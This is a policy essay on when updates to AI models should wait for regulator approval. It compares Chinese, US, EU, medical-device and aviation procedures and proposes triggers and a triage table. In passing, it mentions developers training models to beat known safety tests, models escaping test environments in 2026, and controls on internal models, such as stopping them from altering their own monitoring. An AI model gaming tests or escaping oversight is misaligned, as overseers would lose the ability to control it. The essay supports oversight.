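China's rules call the procedure a filing, and the 2022 provisions on algorithms let a provider file its algorithm up to 10 working days after its service begins. In practice, providers of public chatbots wait for the CAC to list the service before they launch it, so the filing works like a licence. China's Administrative Licensing Law generally bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules, which may be one reason for the milder word. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the Chinese system as a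 registration process that turned into licensing and warns that American reviews could follow the same path. Its description of the Chinese system fits how providers behave, though its warning about the United States is an opinion.

### When a filed model changes

A provider in China has to consult several rules, because no single one covers every change to a filed model:

- **Changes to the filed information.** Under the 2022 algorithm provisions, the provider must update its filing within 10 working days after the change. The filing includes the type of algorithm, the kind of service and the provider's self-assessment.
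- **Changes that increase a service's influence on the public.** Under security assessment rules from 2018, a provider must assess new functions that affect public opinion, as well as new technology that greatly changes the service's influence. It must submit its report before it introduces them.
- **Important model updates.** Under the 2024 requirements, the provider must carry out its own security assessment again after an important update or upgrade.

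A provider that retrains its chatbot to write better code may only need to repeat its own assessment, if the filed information stays accurate. If the provider adds a feature that lets users publish the chatbot's answers to a large audience, it should submit a report first, because the feature gives the service a new way to spread opinions. If it replaces the model with one of a different type, it must at least update the filing.

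The 2024 requirements do not define an "important" update, so the provider is the first to judge whether a change counts, as an AI developer is under the EU's Code. A cautious provider could ask its provincial office before launching a new version, particularly if the office tested the previous version.

China also requires providers to correct a model that produces illegal content. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers such content must stop the output, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report to the authorities. The provider may therefore have to alter a model soon after the CAC has examined it. If every retrained version had to wait for a new filing, these corrections would take longer.

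### Compared with an aviation approval

The table sets both procedures beside the prior approval of a change in aviation.

| | Aviation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Binding law, with penalties for changing without approval | An executive order that disclaims licensing, plus separate export controls | Binding rules, under the name of a filing |
| Published criteria | Lists and tests in public rules | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | Public standard with minimum test scores |
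| Time limit for a decision | Often none for the authority | Up to 30 days' access, with no decision required | 30 working days for an algorithm filing, but none in the Interim Measures for the wider assessment |
| Reasons and appeal | Often both | Neither under the order | Reasons for an incomplete algorithm filing, and general routes of appeal |
| Later changes | Rules decide which ones need approval | Not public | Some reports before a change, other duties after it |

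The American procedure differs most from aviation's in whether the government must give reasons and whether companies can appeal. An air traffic authority that rejects a safety argument must explain why. An American airline can ask the FAA to reconsider a decision on its operations specifications, and companies can take many of EASA's decisions to a board of appeal. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act against Anthropic, the company could not have challenged the decision in court on most of the usual grounds, though it could still have brought a constitutional claim.

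Five senators asked senior officials in a letter on 3 August what standards determine whether a model is a security risk that warrants restrictions, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The government may have good reasons to classify parts of its benchmark, because a detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models to score below the threshold. Those reasons apply much less to the review procedure, because publishing who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object would not reveal any test questions.

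The Interim Measures do not set out a specific appeal against a refusal to list a service. A company can still use the general procedures in Chinese law for challenging an official decision, first through administrative review and then in court, but it may be reluctant to do so if it depends on the CAC's goodwill for its next product.

Aviation is a poor model for time limits. China's 30 working days for an algorithm filing is more definite than anything in ORO.GEN.130. The American 30-day period is less strict than it looks, because GPT-5.6 spent another 13 days with selected partners after a month of government previews.

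In aviation, later changes can be compared with a written description of what the regulator approved, such as an airline's operations specifications. China's filing gives the CAC a partial description, but it was designed for algorithms in general and may show little about what a retrained model can do. In the United States, no public document records which version of GPT-5.6 the government tested or which safeguards it relied on, so outsiders cannot tell when a later version differs enough to make the tests out of date.

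## Choosing which AI changes should wait for a regulator

A law that made some AI updates wait for approval would have to specify which ones. It could do so with triggers, which are stated conditions that, once met, require an assessment, a notification or a regulator's review.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three kinds of trigger to replace vague terms such as "material change":

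- A capability trigger applies when an update raises test scores by more than a set amount, significantly changes what the model refuses to do, or gives it a dangerous new ability. The developer would then have to evaluate the model again in full.
- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The developer would have to update its documentation.
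- A component trigger applies when the developer changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool. The developer would have to log the change and disclose it within a fixed period.

None of these would make an update wait for a regulator. A trigger for prior approval has to be more selective, because each false alarm delays a harmless update. Eight candidate triggers are worth testing against hard cases.

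### Computing power and capability

**More training compute.** Requiring approval above a set amount of training compute would give the earliest warning and leave little room for dispute, because a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use before training begins. The rule would catch a large new training run but miss an update that adds a tool or gives the model more time to work on each answer. A developer could stay under the limit by splitting one run into several updates or by training the model on a stronger model's answers. Counting all training compute since the last review would prevent the splitting, but not the use of a stronger model's answers.

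Computing power is more useful for deciding when to test a model, as with the Code's quicker tests during training, than for deciding when to hold it back.

**Crossing a capability threshold** is a trigger more closely tied to the danger itself, but test scores are uncertain. Suppose an update needs approval if the model scores above 55% on a test of planning cyberattacks, and the model completes 50 of 100 tasks. The margin of error is about 10 points, so its true score could be as high as 60%. If the rule used the upper end of that range, the update would need approval, which would give the developer a reason to test more thoroughly. If the model also scored 50% on 1,000 tasks, the upper end would be 53%, below the limit.

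The trigger would miss dangers that the tests do not measure, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. It would also miss changes in how a model reaches its answers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in government agencies, gives the example of a model that, after retraining, bases its decisions on medical evidence instead of work history. The model might be just as accurate as before but decide in favor of different people.

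A developer could avoid the trigger by training its model to do well on the known safety tests, or by setting its own threshold. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Google DeepMind had removed the example of a doubling in pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A regulator that relied on this trigger would therefore need to set the threshold, or at least approve changes to it.

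### Safeguards, tools and access

One trigger for prior approval would be a change that weakens a safeguard, such as loosening a filter or removing a limit on what users may ask. The hard cases are changes that make a safeguard slightly weaker but much less annoying. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, and a new version blocks 98.5% and 1%. The share of dangerous requests blocked falls by only half a percentage point, but out of 100,000 such requests, 1,500 would get through instead of 1,000, an increase of 50%. The trigger should therefore be based on how many dangerous requests get past the filter.

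A safeguard can also weaken without any change by the developer, for instance when attackers find a way around it. A developer could avoid the trigger by adding a second safeguard and arguing that the overall protection is the same. That may be true, but a regulator's review should check such claims.

**New tools or autonomy.** A model can gain new capabilities without retraining. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a provider that adds planning and outside tools to a chat system. The system might then take part in high-risk work, such as recruitment, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose.

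Requiring approval for each new tool would catch this, but it would also require approval for adding a calculator. It would miss tools that customers connect themselves. A developer could also avoid it by getting approval for a general-purpose connector, which would let users attach almost anything later. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that nobody can measure a substantial modification without a defined boundary around what the system may become while running. A better trigger would be a new power to act, such as spending money or running code on other people's computers.

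**Wider access.** The Code lists the number of users and the release strategy among possible sources of systemic risk. Under a trigger based on access, a developer would need approval before extending a model from selected partners to the public, or before publishing its weights. The trigger would not cover the harm that one malicious customer could do with a restricted model.

A developer could avoid this trigger by calling a release a test. CERRE describes common practices such as "private previews" for business customers and comparisons in which some users receive answers from an unreleased version. These trials are useful because real users find problems that fixed tests miss. A limit on the number of people involved, whatever the company calls the trial, would allow testing but prevent a full launch.

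### Frameworks and the change procedure

Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and found about 300 material changes to existing commitments. Three-quarters of these weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Most developers also published accounts of their changes, but these accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, though they mentioned the general type of commitment for about half of those. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

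For example, OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The next version made this discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change. AI models did much of the classification in Zhu's study, and no other person independently checked it, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

These results make it harder to require approval only for changes that weaken a framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework alone weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, so a regulator would have to judge the revision as a whole. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A regulator would need that list in any case. A company could still avoid needing approval by writing vague commitments from the start. The requirement also wouldn't apply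 to a company that left its commitments unchanged but stopped following them.

A developer that raises its own threshold for what counts as a material update can exempt many later updates with one edit. Aviation regulators in Britain and Australia require approval for changes to an airline's procedure for managing changes. Some AI developers already have to write an equivalent procedure. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 both require large developers to describe how they classify changes to their models.

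Such changes should be rare, so reviewing them would take few resources. The trigger would miss a developer that applied an unchanged procedure badly. A developer could also avoid the trigger by keeping the published procedure general and putting the real criteria in an internal manual. The regulator would therefore need to approve the detailed criteria too, and audit some decisions made under them.

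### Small updates that add up

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that a model's abilities may grow substantially without a reassessment if the developer describes each step as immaterial. The remedy is for the developer to compare every version with a fixed baseline, similar to the Code's safe reference models. That baseline would be the last version the regulator reviewed.

American medical device law has a safeguard of this kind. A manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, if the existing device has changed under a pre-agreed plan, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version from before those changes.

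A fixed baseline would miss changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together, as on the 737 MAX. It can also miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system has not changed, but the ratings it receives now follow a different pattern, so it may perform worse. A developer should therefore tell companies that build on its model when it updates the model, and test the most important combinations of systems.

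A developer could also avoid the trigger by changing the baseline or by not recording every version. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models over 19 months. None of the nine developers they examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one in the safety evaluation. The hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents changes the code. Regulators could require such codes for models, prompts and filters.

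### Lists, selective review and delegated approval

A fixed list is the easiest design for developers to follow, because they can look up whether a change needs approval, but it dates quickly. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years. A new kind of update could become common and disappear again in that time. CERRE suggests a general test, supported by guidance listing examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. This would allow for unfamiliar cases but would be less predictable than a binding list.

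In the second design, developers notify the regulator of changes, and the regulator chooses which to review. Air traffic authorities choose by weighing how complex or unfamiliar the safety argument is and how severe the consequences could be. To adopt this design for AI, the EU would have to require notice before release and a short wait, perhaps five or ten business days, while the AI Office decided whether to review the change. This design handles new kinds of change better than a list, but it depends on informative notices and on staff having time to read them.

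The third design is delegated approval, in which someone else makes the decision under the regulator's supervision. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced a form of it for certain high-risk AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the AI Act requires an outside assessment of such a system, the AI Office is responsible for assessing it before release. The Commission must assign the work to notified bodies, which are independent organisations that test products. It can withdraw the assignment immediately if a body does the work badly.

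Approval by a notified body would be more independent than letting a developer's own employees approve its updates, as Boeing's staff did for some design findings. However, the developer pays the notified body, which may want to keep a valuable customer. There may also be too few qualified assessors. The Code already lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found none who are qualified.

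*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy proposal, would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access and would review safeguards during development, much as government examiners do at large banks. They would hear about changes early, which could shorten any later review. But examiners who work beside the same staff for years may become reluctant to challenge them, so the government would need to rotate the examiners.

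### Plans of permitted changes

In the fourth design, the developer and the regulator agree in advance on a range of changes and the tests each must pass. The regulator reviews this plan once, and the developer can then make those changes without further approval. An airline's approved procedure for lesser changes works similarly, but a plan for AI would also need measurable limits on the results.

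The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, paragraph 4 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

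Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change in advance. This wording predates the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended Article 43. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

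Suppose a retailer retrains its hiring software every year on the latest job applications. If the provider planned and assessed this from the start, it may not need a new assessment. But the retraining could make the software less accurate for some groups of applicants. *Update Opacity* (2026) warns that a planned update can have unplanned effects on compliance, which would make a new assessment necessary.

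CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that plans for almost every kind of retraining would rarely need another assessment. For most types of high-risk system, including hiring software, the provider carries out the assessment itself and no regulator approves the plan. Article 43(4) may therefore hold the provider only to limits it set for itself.

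Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Changes that would normally require a new submission don't need one if they follow the plan. The device must already be safe and effective without the changes, so a manufacturer can't get an inadequate product authorised by promising to fix it in later updates.

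Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for an AI device should have three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their effects.

Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, explains that the manufacturer should assess the effects of changes individually and cumulatively. A manufacturer that departs from the plan or makes a change outside it needs a new submission.

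Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan allows retraining every three months if each new version detects at least 92% of cancers overall and at least 90% for every skin tone. One new version detects 94% overall but only 88% for patients with dark skin. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that the company record this failure and not release the version. The company would need to make a new submission if it wanted the software to detect a different disease.

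The example also shows why averages are a poor basis for approval. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, likewise argues that developers should not deploy an update merely because average test results have improved.

In 2025, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said companies were still proposing plans for changes that required no submission, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. She also asked for enough detail to give reviewers confidence in the changes. An AI regulator would probably also receive plans covering changes that need no submission, since a developer unsure of the rules might include every change.

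Plans are harder to write for general-purpose models. A cancer detector has one purpose and a known measure of success, while a general-purpose model can do far more than anyone can test. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems have no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline to compare changes against. The Model Report could partly fill this gap, because it must list foreseeable conditions that would undermine the developer's safety argument.

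A plan for a frontier model could permit further post-training as long as test results stayed within fixed limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and refusals of dangerous requests. It should require the developer to measure the total change from the version the regulator reviewed and to do some open-ended testing, and it should expire after perhaps six months. The testing would still miss a problem nobody had thought to test for, so a plan is best suited to familiar changes that the developer can undo quickly.

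### How many reviews would be open at once

The average number of open reviews follows from a simple formula:

open reviews = arrival rate × review time

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in November 2026 that Google had released four models in seven weeks. If each needed a 30-day review, Google would have an average of about 2.4 models under review at any time (4 ÷ 49 × 30). The table applies this pace to the 5 to 15 developers that the Code's chairs expected the safety chapter to cover.

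| Developers | Open reviews if every model needs one | Open reviews if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 37 | 3.7 |

If each review took four people full time, 37 open reviews would need about 147 staff, more than the 100 that the chairs wanted for the AI Office's whole safety unit. Reviewing one model in ten would need about 15 people, but the regulator would also have to read nearly nine notices a week to choose which models to review. If each notice took two people two days, the reading would need about seven more people.

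A regulator without enough staff would fall further and further behind. Suppose it could handle 30 reviews at a time and finished each in 30 days, so that it completed one a day. If 15 developers together submitted 1.2 models a day, about 80 models would be waiting after a year.

These figures probably overstate the number of new models, since Google's pace was unusually fast. But they leave out changes to models already in service. If developers made ten notifiable changes for every new model, reviewing them all would mean 122 to 367 open reviews. Reviewing one in ten would mean 12 to 37, the same as reviewing every new model. A regulator would need pre-agreed plans to reduce the number of notices, or it would have to select far fewer than one in ten.

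A shorter review would help, but even a 30-day review would leave almost no time beyond the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations. A regulator could go faster by checking the developer's results instead of running its own tests, but it would then depend more on the developer.

Which updates the regulator reviews matters more than whether it reviews exactly a tenth of them. If 2 updates in 100 were dangerous and the regulator picked 10 at random, it would probably miss both. Random checks help measure how many problems the normal criteria miss, but most reviews should go to updates that raise a specific concern.

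### The case against waiting

The most obvious objection to requiring approval first is delay. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that a full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI, and that requirements should grow with the significance of the change. A delayed update might have made a model more accurate, or better at finding security flaws before attackers did. Suppose 1% of updates are harmful and a review detects half of those. The regulator would have to review 200 updates, on average, for each harmful one it stopped. If each review took 30 days, the delays would total more than 16 years. That much delay could be justified to prevent a catastrophe, but not to prevent a fault that the developer could reverse within hours.

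The regulator would also compete for scarce experts with the companies it supervised. The Code's chairs urged the Commission to pay more and recruit faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done. The Digital Omnibus now requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but it makes them subject to the normal budget procedure and doesn't specify a number of staff. If the regulator hired people who would otherwise have tested models for developers, the developers' own checks would weaken, offsetting some of the gain in oversight.

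Approval can also give false reassurance. European aviation authorities have approved changes without seeing the airline's risk assessment, and an overworked AI regulator could do the same. The public might then trust a model more than the review justified, and the developer might feel less responsible for finding faults. An approval should therefore state which version the regulator examined, which tests it relied on and what it did not check.

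A fixed approval procedure burdens small companies proportionately more than large ones. If preparing an application occupies six people for a month, that is about 0.1% of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees, but 10% at a company with 60. Large companies can also afford lawyers who know what the regulator wants. Critics of the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 raised a similar concern. Published criteria and early advice would help, but exempting a small company would make little sense if its model were as dangerous as a large company's.

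Regulators also risk choosing the wrong rules. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The disclosure and verification it favours would produce evidence for better rules later. The dilemma is a good reason to start with a few approval triggers and revise them, but it does not show that disclosure is enough when an early mistake would be irreversible.

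### The case for waiting

Some releases, such as the publication of a model's weights, cannot be undone. A model kept on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, but the damage from an attack it has already helped carry out may be irreversible. Prior approval has its clearest advantage over later enforcement in such cases, because a fine or a recall comes after the harm.

Developers also judge their own changes while under pressure to release them. They have the best technical knowledge but the strongest reason to reach a convenient answer. Zhu finds that developers disclose weakenings less clearly than improvements, which fits this concern, but draws no conclusion about intent. A regulator has its own reasons to err, such as fear of blame for approving a bad update, but these tend to make it too cautious.

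Outsiders may discover a harmful change late or not at all. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine developers clearly marked safety-related changes in their release notes. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it. One person scored the developers and a co-author checked the evidence, so another assessor might have given a few different scores. Even so, these terms of service make it risky to rely on independent researchers as the main check after release. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, which would help whether or not updates also needed approval.

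The argument for approval is therefore strong for the few changes that could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, provided that a review has a reasonable chance of finding the problem. It is weak for routine changes to a hosted model that the developer can monitor and roll back. Approval also makes sense for changes to the rules themselves, such as a Framework or a classification procedure, because they may affect many later decisions and waiting does little harm while the old rule stays in force.

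### Emergency changes

An approval rule could cause harm if it delayed an urgent fix. If attackers find a way past a filter, the developer should be able to block that method at once. A workable exception would let the developer make a change without prior approval if its main purpose is to reduce an immediate risk, as long as the developer notified the regulator within 24 hours and submitted an assessment within, say, 10 business days.

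The exception should cover only the fix. If a fix and a more capable model are ready at the same time, the developer should release the fix alone and put the new model through the normal procedure. Developers should also be able to return to an earlier version without approval, unless that version has a known flaw that the later one corrected.

Some urgent changes weaken a safeguard. During an outbreak, for example, a biology filter might block questions from hospital laboratories, but loosening it for everyone would also help people with bad intentions. If an agreed plan allowed it, the developer could loosen the filter immediately for laboratories whose identity it had verified, and ask the regulator to decide within 48 hours on any wider change. Developers and regulators should agree on such plans beforehand, as air traffic providers can for volcanic ash.

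### Models used only inside the company

The escapes from test environments in 2026 showed that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The Code requires signatories to judge the risks acceptable before they proceed with developing a model or using it, even internally. But its rule on deliberate changes does not cover internal versions. The AI Act's exemption for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

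A regulator would do better to approve the conditions for using models internally than to approve every internal version. These conditions could include isolation from the internet, monitoring, limits on what the model may do, and a point at which the company must stop and reassess. Developers may produce many versions during training and discard most of them, so requiring approval for each one would be impractical. It could also prevent the tests that reveal whether a version is dangerous.

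The developer could then test new versions freely under those conditions, but would need approval to relax them, for instance to let a model modify the monitoring system or train its successor without close supervision. Inspectors would need to visit the developer or examine its logs, since there would be no customers to notice a breach.

### A sample triage table

The following table is illustrative and does not describe existing law. It assumes that the regulator has legal power to hold a release and that the Model Report records the version the regulator last reviewed. If several rows apply, the developer follows the strictest.

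| Change | What happens before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a model more dangerous than any already public | Approval |
| Upper end of a test score passes a danger threshold that the regulator has set | Approval |
| Weakening a safeguard on which the Model Report relies | Approval, unless an agreed plan permits it |
| Loosening a Framework commitment | Approval, with the old commitment in force meanwhile |
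| Altering the procedure or criteria for classifying changes | Approval |
| Relaxing the agreed conditions for internal use | Approval |
| New power to act, such as spending money or running code on live servers | Ten business days' notice, with possible review |
| Opening a model to the public, or to more people than a set limit | Ten business days' notice, with possible review |
| Total change since the last reviewed version passes a set limit | Ten business days' notice, with possible review |
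| Large increase in training compute | Full testing, then the row that fits the results |
| Change within an agreed plan that passes every test | Entry in a log that the regulator can inspect |
| Urgent protective fix | No wait, but notice within 24 hours |
| Correction with no plausible effect on safety | Internal record |

The rules also need to specify what happens if the regulator does not answer in time. If a change needs only notice, the developer could go ahead after ten business days. If it needs approval, silence should not count as approval, but the regulator should have to decide within 30 days or explain publicly why it needs longer. Without that deadline, a regulator short of staff could hold up a change indefinitely.

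Suppose a developer plans an update that improves a model's programming, lets it run code on live servers, and replaces its filter with one that lets through 50% more dangerous requests. The programming score stays below the danger threshold even at the upper end of its margin of error. The ability to run code on live servers requires ten business days' notice, but the weaker filter requires approval, so the whole update must wait for approval. The developer could keep the old filter and release the rest after the notice period, unless the regulator chose to review it. If the developer later applied to change the filter, the regulator would have to assess the new filter on a model that could already run code on live servers.
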